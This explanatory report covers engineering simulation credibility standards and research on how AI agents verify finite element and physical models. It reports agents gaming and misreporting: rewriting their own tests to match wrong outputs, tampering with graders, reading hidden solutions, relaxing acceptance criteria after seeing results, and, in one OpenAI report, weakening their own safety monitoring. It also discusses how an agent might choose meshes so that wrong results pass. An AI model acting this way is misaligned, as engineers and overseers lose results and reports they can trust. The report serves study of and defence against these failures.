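ASME organizes similar exercises. According to ASME's *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)*, participants receive the same problem statement and then meet to compare results. One workshop was on estimating discretization error from mesh studies.

These exercises test how well a community can solve a type of problem, but they don't certify a participant's next simulation. Someone also has to build the meshes or make the measurements, which is expensive for a single bracket or bone plate.

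### Do maturity scores measure error?

Barna Szabó, an engineer and co-founder of the simulation software company ESRD, criticizes maturity scores because they don't measure the error in a result. ESRD has a commercial interest in how engineers verify their work, but the criticism is largely correct. A team with excellent records and independent reviewers can still calculate a peak stress that is 10% too low, while a team that documents nothing might get the right answer on its first attempt.

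Suppose a project allows a 30% error in the bracket's peak stress. If the engineers use reliable methods to show that the two-cell mesh is off by 25%, they can meet the conditions for level 4 on NASA's scale, even though the bracket is overloaded. The score shows that they met their own requirement, but that requirement was useless for this decision.

ESRD's *Trustworthiness in simulation* calls for an error estimate from a converging sequence of solutions. Such an estimate is more informative than a score, but it also depends on who chose the meshes, as the plate with the hole showed.

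The Columbia accident is the best argument for maturity scores. An inexperienced user applied the Crater model far outside its validated range, other engineers explained away the result, and managers never heard the assumptions in full. These failures mattered more than numerical error, and an error estimate for the calculation wouldn't have revealed them. NASA's scores for whether a simulation suits its intended use and how thoroughly people reviewed it would have pointed to the weaknesses.

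NASA acknowledges that nobody can measure credibility directly and warns against combining the scores into one. The warning is sensible because an average could hide a zero for verification if record keeping scored well. The scores are most useful as a list of what engineers have and haven't checked. A decision maker also needs an error estimate to judge how accurate a particular number is.

### AI agents and analysts who game the check

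Recent documents deal with AI mainly as a type of model. The handbook that NASA (2026) published to accompany its standard comes closer to covering AI agents. It covers AI that serves as the model, produces inputs for a model, or automates part of the simulation work. Under its guidance, engineers should assess how any of these uses affects credibility and tell reviewers and decision makers about the risks.

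The handbook gives no specific rules for an agent that chooses and builds its own meshes, runs a solver and then reports on the result, though such an agent seems to fit the third role. The handbook's detailed advice is about AI models that predict physical behavior, and it concentrates on training data and network design. The handbook also suggests that the standard may apply less to generative AI chatbots that support the work, and a passage about the situation in 2024 places generative AI tools outside the handbook's scope.

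FDA's 2023 guidance covers physics-based simulations but not machine learning models. If an AI agent wrote a conventional finite element model of an implant, the guidance would apparently cover it. The recommended checks would be the same as for a human analyst's model.

In January 2025, FDA published a separate draft on AI in decisions about drugs. According to a summary by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), the draft applies the same ideas of influence and consequence to the output of an AI model. That helps when the AI makes the prediction, but an agent that builds a conventional simulation is a different case because the solver makes the prediction.

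Some existing requirements are hard to apply to an AI agent. NASA requires reports to include the education, training and experience of the people who produced the results. That requirement would have drawn attention to the Columbia engineer's lack of practice with Crater. The standard doesn't specify an equivalent for AI agents, though the closest might be their record on similar simulations. ASME (2026) likewise presents its standards as tools for people in particular jobs, such as analysts, simulation engineers and project managers.

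The standards also pay little attention to deliberate manipulation. NASA expects solution verification to catch human errors, such as typing mistakes and accidental interactions with the software. V&V 40's "use error" is a similar category. None of NASA's 43 requirements specifically addresses an analyst who tries many meshes and reports only the ones that pass.

Several of the rules would still make this harder. An analyst can't easily lower an acceptance criterion that is already on record, and a plan that FDA has seen limits later changes. Independent reviewers who build their own mesh could find an error that doesn't show up on the analyst's meshes. But NASA doesn't require a review, and FDA only recommends submitting a plan. An analyst who wants to game the check can therefore comply with the rules and still choose the meshes after seeing the results.

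## How well do AI agents check their own simulations?

AI agents usually test their simulation code before they submit it, but their tests miss many mistakes. In experiments by Hamdi and colleagues, agents submitted 926 finite element programs, and 249 of them (27%) were wrong. The agents had run at least some checks of their own on all 249. Credibility standards often let engineers rely on the analyst's own checks, so the quality of an agent's checks matters whenever the agent is the analyst.

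### Writing a program and writing a test

Hamdi and colleagues set 17 programming tasks. One of the easier tasks is to divide a disk into triangles. Harder ones involve simulating thin plates that bend, metal that stays deformed after unloading, and glued layers that pull apart. Each task specifies the equations, inputs and outputs in detail. A program passes only if its results match those of a reference program on a fixed set of inputs.

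In the first experiment, 15 language models attempted each task five times and could not run any code. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 87.1% of its programs correct. The models also wrote tests, again without running them. A test succeeded if it accepted the reference program and rejected every faulty version the team had prepared for it. On average, 49.9% of Fable 5.1's tests succeeded.

How often a model wrote correct programs was a poor guide to how well it wrote tests. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best tests, with a success rate of 82.6%. GPT-5.6 Luna came third at 74.3%, although only 54.1% of its programs were correct. In one version of the plate task, Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program in all five attempts, but none of its tests for that task succeeded. These scores depend on the faults the team chose to plant, so they don't directly measure how well a model finds its own mistakes.

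### What running the code adds

In the second experiment, six of the models worked as agents that could run their code, read the results and revise the code. Each used two sets of tools. SimpleAgent, which the team wrote for the study, only lets the model run Python code and submit the result. OpenHands, a general-purpose system, also gives it access to files, a command line and the internet.

The team measured how often an agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts and how often it succeeds in all three. These rates can differ widely. If an agent solves a task in three of five attempts, its estimated chance of at least one success in three is 100%, because only two attempts failed and any set of three must include a success. Its estimated chance of three successes is 10%, because only one of the ten possible sets of three contains no failures.

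With SimpleAgent, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of at least one success and a 77.1% chance of three. Without running code, it scored 90.6% and 65.9%. The chance of at least one success is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is correct, and an engineer with a new problem has no reference program to check the attempts against.

Running code didn't always help. GPT-5.6 Luna's chance of three successes was about 38% with either set of tools. Kimi K3's fell from 42.9% to 30.6% with OpenHands, partly because many of its runs used up their computing budget before submitting anything.

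### Six ways to miss a mistake

To find out why the agents' own checks had failed, Hamdi and colleagues sorted the 249 wrong submissions into six overlapping categories:

| Weakness in the agent's checks | Share of wrong submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor coverage of shapes, loads or outputs | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for moving solids only on a cube lined up with the axes. The program failed on a distorted mesh. |
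| Generic checks taken as proof | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 relied on checks of symmetry, rigid movement and the volume of a cube. Its program also failed on a distorted mesh. |
| An error shared by program and test | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material constant in the same way in both. The program failed four of five benchmark checks. |
| Tests changed to fit the result | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output. |
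| Untested late edits | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula after its tests had passed. A running total that can only grow then became negative. |
| Ineffective assertions | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected displacement, so an answer of zero would have passed. |

Of the 249 cases, 220 had at least one of the first two weaknesses. The cube shows how an agent's choice of mesh can hide a coding mistake. A finite element program describes the shape of each cell with a small matrix. For a cube lined up with the axes, every entry off the diagonal is zero, so a program that swaps the matrix's rows and columns still gets the right answer, though it gets the wrong one on a distorted cell. Testing on stretched and skewed meshes, as Roy advises, would expose this kind of mistake.

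Generic checks are necessary but can miss many errors. For example, a program that doubled the stiffness of every material would pass all three of GLM-5.2's checks, even though the displacements it computed would be half the correct size.

An error shared by a program and its test is harder to find, because adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose a specification gives a steel's hardening constant as 20 gigapascals (GPa), meaning the slope of stress against permanent strain, but an agent reads it as the slope against total strain. If the steel has a stiffness of 200 GPa and yields at 200 MPa, the agent's program computes a stress of 240 MPa at a total strain of 0.3%, when the correct value is 236.4 MPa. The agent then calculates the test's expected value from the same misreading and also gets 240 MPa, so the test passes with an exact match. An inverse crime can hide errors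 in the same way, because the model that generates the synthetic data is also used to recover the parameters from it.

The agents that changed tests to fit a result changed only their own, not the benchmark's, and being in this category doesn't show that they meant to deceive anyone. Of the 15 cases of late edits, 14 came from SimpleAgent, which accepted a submission if the agent's latest run had ended without a crash, even if that run had tested an earlier version. A simple fix would be for the tool to submit exactly the version that passed.

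The percentages are less certain than they look, because language models assigned the labels. Three models judged each case separately and agreed completely on 104 of the 249, and a fourth model decided the rest. The judges also saw the reference program and knew which inputs each submission had failed, which makes it easy to blame poor coverage in hindsight. Nobody labeled the correct submissions, whose tests may have been just as weak. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how many of the failures better tests would have prevented.

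### A tester that can't read the code

Because so many agents had misjudged their own work, Hamdi and colleagues split the job between a coder agent and a tester agent. Both received the specification. The tester could run a compiled copy of the program but couldn't see its source code or the coder's conversation. The coder received written feedback and the names of failed tests, but not the tests themselves. The tester kept its tests from one version of the program to the next, and only it could approve a submission.

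With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Fable 5.1 as tester, the chance of three successes in three attempts was 88.8%, the highest in the study. With the roles reversed, it was 84.7%.

One run shows how the arrangement can help. Fable 5.1, as coder, wrote a program for rubber-like materials and checked it on a uniform stretch, where it matched the exact solution to about eleven decimal places. Astra tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. The coder corrected one formula, which left four failures. Astra then moved the whole boundary sideways by the same amount, which should have moved the interior equally, but the point in the middle ended up in the wrong place. This helped the coder find a wrong derivative. The third version passed the benchmark and all 27 tests Astra had built up by then.

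But the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the roles. The team never ran Astra or Fable 5.1 as a single agent. The 88.8% can only be compared with the models' scores of 68.8% and 79.4% from single attempts without running code, while the pair could run programs and revise them up to 50 times. A fair comparison would give a single agent the same models and amount of computation.

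The pair's remaining failures also show the limits of a separate tester. All six wrong submissions from the better pair involved the Specht element, a triangular cell for thin plates with unusually complicated formulas. Four came from the task of writing those formulas, and two from a plate task in which the program had to derive them. The tester approved the wrong program each time. Yet both models had scored perfectly on tests for these formulas in the earlier test-writing experiment. In that experiment, the team told the models which properties to test and planted the faults, which were evidently easier to catch than the mistakes the models make themselves.

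### Who computes the evidence?

Four other systems from 2026 have checks built in. Wilke (2026), in *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, describes agents that turn a photograph of a part into a stress report. The agents of Du, Sun and Yang (2026), in *AutoNumerics*, write solvers for equations that a user describes in plain language. A different Yang, Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, adds a "judge" that examines simulations from 12 scientific fields. And Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *AutoMOOSE*, use a "skeptic" to test simulations of how the internal structure of metals changes. The systems differ in who produces the evidence that a result is right:

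| System | Evidence | Who computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Residuals | The solver under test |
| Wilke | A second run on a coarser mesh | Another agent, running on the same language model |
| Yang | Stability conditions, residuals and conservation checks | A judge agent, using a specification that a language model wrote |
| Manna and colleagues | Physical laws that the finished run should obey | A skeptic agent, using the run's output |

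Evidence from the solver under test is the weakest. AutoNumerics requires every generated solver to return its own residual and, when no exact solution is available, judges the solver by it. As the two-cell bracket showed, a solver can satisfy its own discretized equations perfectly and still be far from the correct answer. For one fluid-like equation without an exact solution, Du and colleagues report a residual of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ from a method that approximates derivatives by differences between values at grid points. Such methods are rarely that accurate, so the residual probably measures how well the program solved its discretized equations rather than how closely it satisfied the original one.

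Comparisons with exact solutions are more informative. Of the 19 test problems with exact solutions, the system solved 11 to within about one part in a million, but it was 61% off on one problem and 98% off on another. The system ran on GPT-4.1, which is now old. A newer model would probably write better solvers, but it would still be reporting on its own results.

Yang's judge works outside the solver. It checks the problem and the chosen method before the run, and the residuals, conservation laws and physical limits after it. Across 134 test cases, the share of wrong answers that came with no warning was 42% without the judge, 6% with only the checks before the run, and 1.5% with both sets of checks. On 72 problems from 12 outside scientists, the success rate was 89% with the judge and 53% without it. Yang declares a significant conflict of interest because Yang's company is developing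 the system, but a coordinator from outside the company managed the 72 problems.

The judge depends on a specification that another agent writes from the user's request. That agent wrote the wrong equations for four of 20 requests designed to cause trouble. Yang reports in one passage that the judge caught all four errors, and in another that it catches 75% of such errors. If the judge misses a wrong specification, its error bound applies to the wrong problem. This is also the main weakness of the certificates for solvers written by language models.

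The skeptic in AutoMOOSE takes a finished run and tries to show that it breaks a physical law. In a metal made of many small crystals, called grains, larger grains grow by absorbing smaller ones, so the number of grains should never rise and should fall at a rate that follows a known formula. Of 25 tasks, 19 ran to completion with the number of grains falling, and 15 of those passed all the tests. The other four narrowly missed the required fit to the formula, so the skeptic may have rejected some sound results.

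The skeptic's test could also accept a wrong number. In one demonstration, Manna and colleagues set the energy barrier that controls grain growth to 0.230 electronvolts and simulated several temperatures. The test requires the growth rates to lie close to a straight line on a suitable graph. The three measurable rates passed with a fit of 0.99, above the required 0.90, but the slope of the line gave a barrier of 0.296 electronvolts, 29% too high. A separate test on individual runs would have flagged the coldest of the three. The likely cause of the error was the small number of grains, because 1,000 simulations corrected for sample size gave 0.228 electronvolts.

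None of the skeptic's listed tests compares results on different meshes. Instead, the agent that writes the input is supposed to keep cells no wider than a quarter of the width of the boundary between two grains. In the same demonstration, the boundaries were 14 nanometers wide, so the limit was 3.5 nanometers, but the starting mesh had cells about 10.4 nanometers wide. The program can refine its mesh during a run, which may have brought the cells within the limit.

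### A mesh study with only two meshes

Of the four systems, Wilke's comes closest to doing a mesh study. From one photograph of a steel shelf bracket, agents inferred its dimensions, its material and a load of 200 newtons, built a mesh with 171,504 nodes and wrote a report. This took 22 minutes and cost about a dollar. One agent also repeated the main calculation on a coarser mesh with 35,591 nodes:

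| Quantity | Coarse mesh | Fine mesh | Change, relative to fine mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest deflection | 11.06 mm | 10.77 mm | 2.7% |
| Peak stress | 1,166 MPa | 1,651 MPa | 29% |

Both quantities exceeded the 2% limit. The agent still recorded a "conditional pass," which leaves a warning for the supervising engineer but doesn't send the mesh back for improvement.

The agent had a good reason to disregard the peak stress. It occurs where the model holds the edge of a screw hole rigidly in place, and the computed stress there keeps rising as the mesh gets finer. But the agent should then have tested the stress used in the strength assessment, the bending stress at the bracket's corner. The system compared that stress with a hand calculation of 480 MPa, but Wilke reports no value for it on the coarse mesh. The mesh check therefore covered only the deflection, one of the two quantities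 of interest.

For the deflection, the check doesn't meet the conditions for a valid mesh study. An observed order can't be calculated from only two meshes, so nobody can tell whether the results are in the asymptotic range. The cell counts suggest that the fine mesh's cells are about 1.76 times narrower on average, but some cells may not have changed at all, as happened with the plate with the hole. Wilke gives cell sizes only for the fine mesh, where they range from 0.5 millimeters at the bend to 3 millimeters elsewhere.

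The 2.7% that the agent compared with its limit also isn't an error estimate. With Roache's safety factor of 3 for two meshes, the GCI is about 4% if the error shrinks at second order and about 11% if it shrinks at first order. The conclusion for this bracket is the same either way, because the deflection is more than four times the allowed 2.5 millimeters.

The system then doubled the bracket's thickness and simulated it again. The bending stress fell to 156.6 MPa, still above the allowable stress of 133 MPa. The new design therefore failed the stated criterion, but the agent again recorded a conditional result. A finer mesh doesn't help when the agent relaxes the criterion after seeing the result.

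Wilke measured the real bracket and found that the agents had underestimated both its length and its thickness by 17%. In the simple formula for a bending beam, these errors cancel in the deflection but make the stress 20% too high. A mesh study can't detect either error, since every mesh has the same wrong shape. Wilke argues that a professional engineer must review such reports, and acknowledges that language models also run the quality checks.

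### Accepting a motor that creates energy

An evaluator can also test an agent's model against measurements. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) treated agents like an engineering firm supplying a model to a client. The agents received a description of a device, usually with measurements, and had to model it in Modelica, a language for describing physical systems as connected components such as springs and motors. The study covered 16 language models and five devices.

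One agent's model of a battery-powered drive had an error of only 1.03 times the sensor noise, even in an experiment the agent hadn't used for fitting. It also passed five more experiments that no agent had seen. But in one experiment, the modeled motor took in 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy.

The mistake was in a constant that appears in two of the motor's equations, where it determines the torque for a given current and the voltage that the motor generates at a given speed. The agent fitted the constant separately in each equation and got two different values. The torque was right, but the generated voltage was too low by a factor of about 1.87, as were the battery's voltage, resistance and inductance. Because every term in the electrical equation was too low by the same factor, the equation still gave the correct current. The measurements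 covered only current and speed, so more of them would not have revealed the problem.

A simple energy balance reveals this error but not the error in the one-cell strap. Frochte and Schmidt added the energy check only after a model like this had passed their earlier tests, and then applied it to every model it suited.

Most of the rejected models had a more obvious flaw. On the simulated devices, 46 models followed the rules and contained the agent's fitted values but didn't match the measurements closely enough. Of these, 40 already missed the threshold on the data the agent had used for fitting. The agents knew the noise level and could have checked this with a single division. In about half of these 40 cases, the agent mentioned the mismatch in its own report but delivered the model anyway.

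The original instructions didn't include a threshold for how close a match had to be. When Frochte and Schmidt added one in a follow-up experiment, the agents compared their results with it and reported when they fell short. More of their models also passed.

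## Do AI agents exploit meshes, tests and environments they can influence?

AI agents exploit tests and environments, and in studies from 2026 some models did so in more than half of their runs. Optimizers also exploit meshes, even without intent. But nobody seems to have measured how often AI agents manipulate meshes on purpose.

### Checkerboards

A well-understood case comes from topology optimization, a method for deciding where a part should have material and where it should have holes. The engineer specifies the region the part may occupy, the loads, the supports and the amount of material. The program divides the region into cells and gives each one a density from 0 (empty) to 1 (solid). It then repeatedly calculates how far the part bends and adjusts the densities to make it stiffer.

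Without safeguards, the optimized design often contains areas where solid and empty cells alternate in a checkerboard pattern. *Lagrangian-Eulerian Multi-Density Topology Optimization with the Material Point Method* (2020) describes such designs as mathematically optimal but meaningless in reality. In a real part, the solid squares would touch only at their corners, with no width of steel there to carry a force.

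The program overrates the stiffness of a checkerboard pattern because of the cells it uses. In the most common type, the four corners can move but the edges always stay straight. Solid cells that meet at a corner share a mesh point, so the program passes force between them through that point. If someone pulls evenly on a large checkerboard, the forces on each shared point cancel, and every solid cell stretches by the same amount. The computed stiffness is then half that of a solid plate in every direction, while the best real pattern that uses half the material and is equally stiff in all directions is only a quarter as stiff as the plate.

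A common setting increases the checkerboard's scoring advantage. Engineers want parts made of solid steel and empty space, so they often make partly dense cells artificially weak, for example by setting stiffness proportional to the cube of density. An area at half density then has an eighth of the stiffness of solid steel. A checkerboard uses the same amount of material but appears four times as stiff. The optimizer can exploit this flaw without any information about it, because it keeps whatever changes improve the score.

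A finer mesh reveals the error. The same error occurs with heat, where it is easiest to calculate. For a checkerboard of metal and perfectly insulating squares, a program calculates 50% of the conductivity of solid metal with one cell per square and 31% with four. The result keeps falling toward the true value of zero as the cells shrink. *Modular-topology optimization of structures and mechanisms with free material design and clustering* (2021) lists the remedy of placing the material on the original mesh but evaluating the design on a finer one, which amounts to having a working mesh and an acceptance mesh. Another remedy is to use more flexible cells, with edges that can bend.

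The traditional remedy is a filter. A density filter replaces each cell's density with a weighted average of the densities in and around it. A sensitivity filter does the same with the program's estimates of how much each cell affects the stiffness. *Data-driven topology optimization of spinodoid metamaterials with seamlessly tunable anisotropy* (2020) uses weights that decrease linearly with distance, reaching zero at a cut-off radius. With a radius of 1.5 cell widths, the cell itself has a weight of 1.5, each neighbor across an edge has 0.5 and each diagonal neighbor has about 0.09. Averaging the densities of a checkerboard with these weights makes the solid cells 48% dense and the empty ones 52% dense. Under the cube rule, material at these densities has only about an eighth of the stiffness of solid steel, so the optimizer gets no benefit from a checkerboard.

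Filters also prevent unrealistically thin members, according to *STORX* (2026). They stop the optimizer from producing patterns that the stiffness calculation gets wrong, but they don't correct the calculation, so somebody has to know about those patterns first. When a program stores several densities inside each cell to get finer detail, similar patterns can appear within the cells. In methods that adjust the stiffness of each cell directly, a checkerboard may not show up in the pictures engineers look at.

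### Floating panels and slivers

Brenner and colleagues had the same kind of problem with a search guided by a language model. They wanted a three-dimensional arrangement of solar panels that would collect more energy than a flat panel over a summer day in Boston. In their search system, called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a language model reads a program that generates a panel layout, along with the layout's score, and writes a modified version of the program. The score is the energy the layout collects in a day, as calculated by a simulator based on code from a 2012 study. The simulator divides each panel into small patches. At every time step, it traces a ray from the center of each patch toward the sun to check whether another panel blocks it.

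The first search found layouts about four times as efficient as a flat panel. Some of their panels hung in midair near the top of the permitted space, so that light could pass underneath. The simulator didn't require panels to be supported, a gap in the specification that a finer discretization wouldn't have closed. The team added a test that starts from the panels touching the ground and follows shared corners from panel to panel. Layouts with panels the test can't reach get a heavy penalty.

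The next search exploited the discretization. It produced slivers thinner than a millimeter and stacks of overlapping panels with tiny gaps between them. At that scale, the ray tracer failed to register that one panel was blocking another, so several panels could collect the same light without casting shadows. The search also placed panels outside the permitted space to avoid shadows. The team then penalized overlapping panels and tightened the limits on position.

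The team made these repairs by repeatedly running a search, examining the best layouts for violations of physics, and patching the simulator or the score. Antigravity, Google's coding agent, examined the layouts with a human expert and wrote the patches. It had also reproduced the original simulation at the start of the project. An AI agent therefore helped decide which results were physical, using a simulator it had helped build. Brenner and colleagues don't report how many violations the agent and the expert each found, so it's unclear whether the agent could have done this job alone.

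Several designs survived. The paper describes a space 20 meters wide, but its energy totals would fit a device only a few centimeters wide, so the ratios are more useful:

| Design | Maximum panel area, relative to the flat panel | Daily energy, relative to the flat panel |
|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1.00 |
| High Table, a roof on two walls | 3 | 1.99 |
| Open Cube, designed by people in 2012 | 5 | 2.24 |
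| Cavity Fin, open to the south with a central divider | 5 | 2.30 |
| Tilted Waffle, a grid of walls | 20 | 2.29 |

The High Table is the most convincing result, because it collects 89% as much energy as the Open Cube with 40% less panel area. The Cavity Fin beats the cube by only 2.9%. Brenner and colleagues give no discretization error for either design and don't report rescoring them with smaller patches or shorter time steps. The Cavity Fin's lead needs such a check because it is small and the search had already exploited the ray tracer.

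The paper also doesn't report how many candidate layouts used each flaw, so it gives no exploit rate. It doesn't show that the language model had information about the flaws. As with the checkerboards, a search that kept high-scoring layouts could have found the flaws without that information.

### Tests within an agent's reach

An AI agent with access to files and a command line can sometimes rewrite the check on its work, whereas a topology optimizer can only exploit a weak one. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, describes early cases in which models tried to raise their scores by modifying tests or scoring code, often successfully. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) distinguish this kind of tampering from leakage, in which an agent gets hold of test data it wasn't supposed to see. Published rates of cheating often combine the two, although leakage leaves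 the test unchanged.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured both kinds in 13 language models. The agents had to process data, search through logs, speed up programs and reconstruct missing records. Every task had an honest solution, and the instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring. A grader outside the agent's reach judged the results on hidden data. Separate rules flagged six kinds of exploit in the activity logs, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative. Besides tampering and leakage, the exploits included skipping required steps and writing solutions that work only on the visible tests.

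The exploit rate is the share of observations with at least one such event. Thaman counts each step of a separate task and each chain of linked tasks as one observation, apparently giving about 275 per model. Rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the comparisons between conditions are more useful now than the rates.

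Later training made a large difference. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share a design and initial training, but their developers then trained DeepSeek-V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes. DeepSeek-V3's exploit rate was only 0.6%. Thaman cautions that the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause, because the models' entire later training differed.

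Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter budgets and extra hidden checks but the same available exploits. The exploit rate rose in all 13 models, to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.3% for R1-Zero. In chains of linked tasks, the rate jumped at five steps. Thaman attributes this to the fifth step being the first one graded on criteria the agent can't see, so the agent can't check its own work. Longer chains also give an agent more opportunities to cheat, but the rate leveled off at six and seven steps, which fits Thaman's explanation better.

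Thaman then hardened the environment by protecting the files used for grading, limiting what agents could read, checking each step separately and randomizing intermediate results. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks that agents completed successfully hardly changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). The 6.5% is higher than the 4.6% average of the 13 main rates, so it presumably covers a different mix of runs. Protecting the grading files and limiting what agents could read were the most effective single measures, but each was much less effective than all four together. Some of the remaining exploits may have gone unnoticed, since the rules only detect exploits that Thaman anticipated.

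Newer models still differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan tests 20 of them in the reward hacking part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios, ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

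Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with a scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using, which is harmful but involves no test. The scores are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself.

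The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that all five models it had tested for cheating attempted it. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside a task's scope or against its rules. The tasks were cybersecurity exercises in which an agent has to break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports rates from 7.8% to 14.1% of 475 runs per model.

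AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds because the language model it used to review each run can miss cases. Asking the agents was even less reliable. They described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, though AISI acknowledges that some may have misunderstood what they were allowed to do. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

### Telling agents not to cheat

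Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, agents attempted it in 33.0% of runs. The rate fell to 18.6% when the instructions asked agents to solve the tasks legitimately and named some banned shortcuts. It fell to 8.5% when the instructions listed more banned actions and warned that the evaluation was monitored and that cheating meant automatic failure.

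Agents solved 26% of the tasks without cheating when they had no instruction, 36% with the first instruction and 34% with the sterner one. Some of the agents that had taken a shortcut could evidently have solved those tasks without it.

The drop from 33.0% probably exaggerates how well agents obey rules. Without an instruction, much of the cheating was searching the web for published solutions, which an agent could reasonably have thought was allowed because the prompt didn't forbid it. Once the rules were explicit, the remaining cheating shifted toward probing the test infrastructure, which is harder to excuse.

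Models also reacted differently to the instructions. Gemini 3 Flash attempted to cheat on 30.4% of tasks without an instruction and 69.6% with the first one, but the sterner version reduced this to zero. Kouremetis (2026), summarizing the study, counts four models in which an instruction backfired. With only 23 tasks per model, some of these changes may be due to chance.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found the same limits in text-based games. They planted exploits in the games so that a program could detect every use. Forbidding exploits lowered the rate in all five models they tested this on, but agents still used some. Telling agents that losing would lead to their replacement made little difference overall, though two of the models cheated less. As in Thaman's study, harder tasks generally led to more cheating. Agents that played several games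 in a row and remembered the earlier ones almost always kept cheating once they had started.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that agents sometimes break a rule while referring to it in their reasoning. A violation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent failed to notice the rule.

Other agents' behavior can influence an agent more than its instructions do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, some of which could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record had any entries. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat and learned that it had succeeded, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer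 had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Catching a cheat is therefore not enough to prevent more cheating if other agents can read about it.

Outside such experiments, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring while following routine instructions.

### Why the rates can't be pooled

Averaging these results into one figure for how often agents cheat would be misleading, because the rate for GPT-5.4 alone varied widely with the test and the instructions. It cheated in 14.1% of runs in AISI's test. In the study by Kouremetis and colleagues, it attempted to cheat on 56.5% of tasks without an instruction and 8.7% with the sternest one. In the games, it never read the hidden solutions but exploited planted bugs in 28% of its attempts.

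| Study | What counts as cheating | What the rate is a share of | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | Any of six kinds of exploit, including leakage | Task steps and chains of tasks | 0–13.9% |
| Gray Swan | Fooling the scorer, undermining the goal or crossing a boundary | Runs, averaged over 25 scenarios | 0.8–62.8% |
| AISI | Actions outside the task's scope or against its rules | 475 runs per model | 7.8–14.1% |
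| Kouremetis and colleagues, without an instruction | Looking up solutions or probing the test infrastructure, successfully or not | 23 tasks per model | 0–65.2% |
| Roth and colleagues | Use of a planted exploit | Series of three games, averaged over four kinds of exploit | 8.5–28.5% |

The choice of denominator can change the cheating rate even within one set of runs. Without an instruction, the 22 models in the cybersecurity study made 506 attempts. They tried to cheat in 33.0% of them and passed by cheating in 15.4%. Of the 210 attempts that passed, 37.1% involved cheating. A reader deciding how far to distrust a pass needs this last figure.

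Two earlier audits of the same benchmark found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute their higher rate partly to using a broader definition and counting failed attempts. They also suspect that the earlier evaluations included instructions discouraging cheating.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of catching agents that cheat on programming problems: hidden tests, a language model acting as judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. A study that used only hidden tests might therefore report a lower rate for the same behavior.

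Finally, each figure depends on how tempting the tasks are. If Gray Swan replaced half of its scenarios with ones that offered no shortcut, every model's score would probably fall, even though the models hadn't changed. Comparisons within each study are more reliable than the figures themselves. Hardening and explicit rules both reduced cheating on a fixed set of tasks, and harder tasks increased it.

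### No measured rate for meshes

None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, measures how often an agent deliberately chooses a mesh to make a wrong result pass. Brenner and colleagues come closest, but their search controlled the shape of the panels, not the number of patches or the length of the time steps. An agent might refine selectively to get a small error band, but this remains theoretical.

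The lack of a rate doesn't mean the behavior is rare. The rates for other exploits can't be used to estimate it, because Roth and colleagues found that a model's behavior with one kind of exploit doesn't predict its behavior with another. For example, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of its attempts but altered them in only 5.7%.

Mesh manipulation may be more common than test tampering. Choosing a mesh is part of the agent's job, so a bad choice breaks no rule and touches no protected file. The honest alternative, a finer mesh, can also take a lot of compute, and agents cheated more when honest work became harder. A numerical flaw is also more like a bug in a game's rules than an answer key, and in the games, models exploited planted bugs in 35% of attempts on average but read hidden solutions in only 13%.

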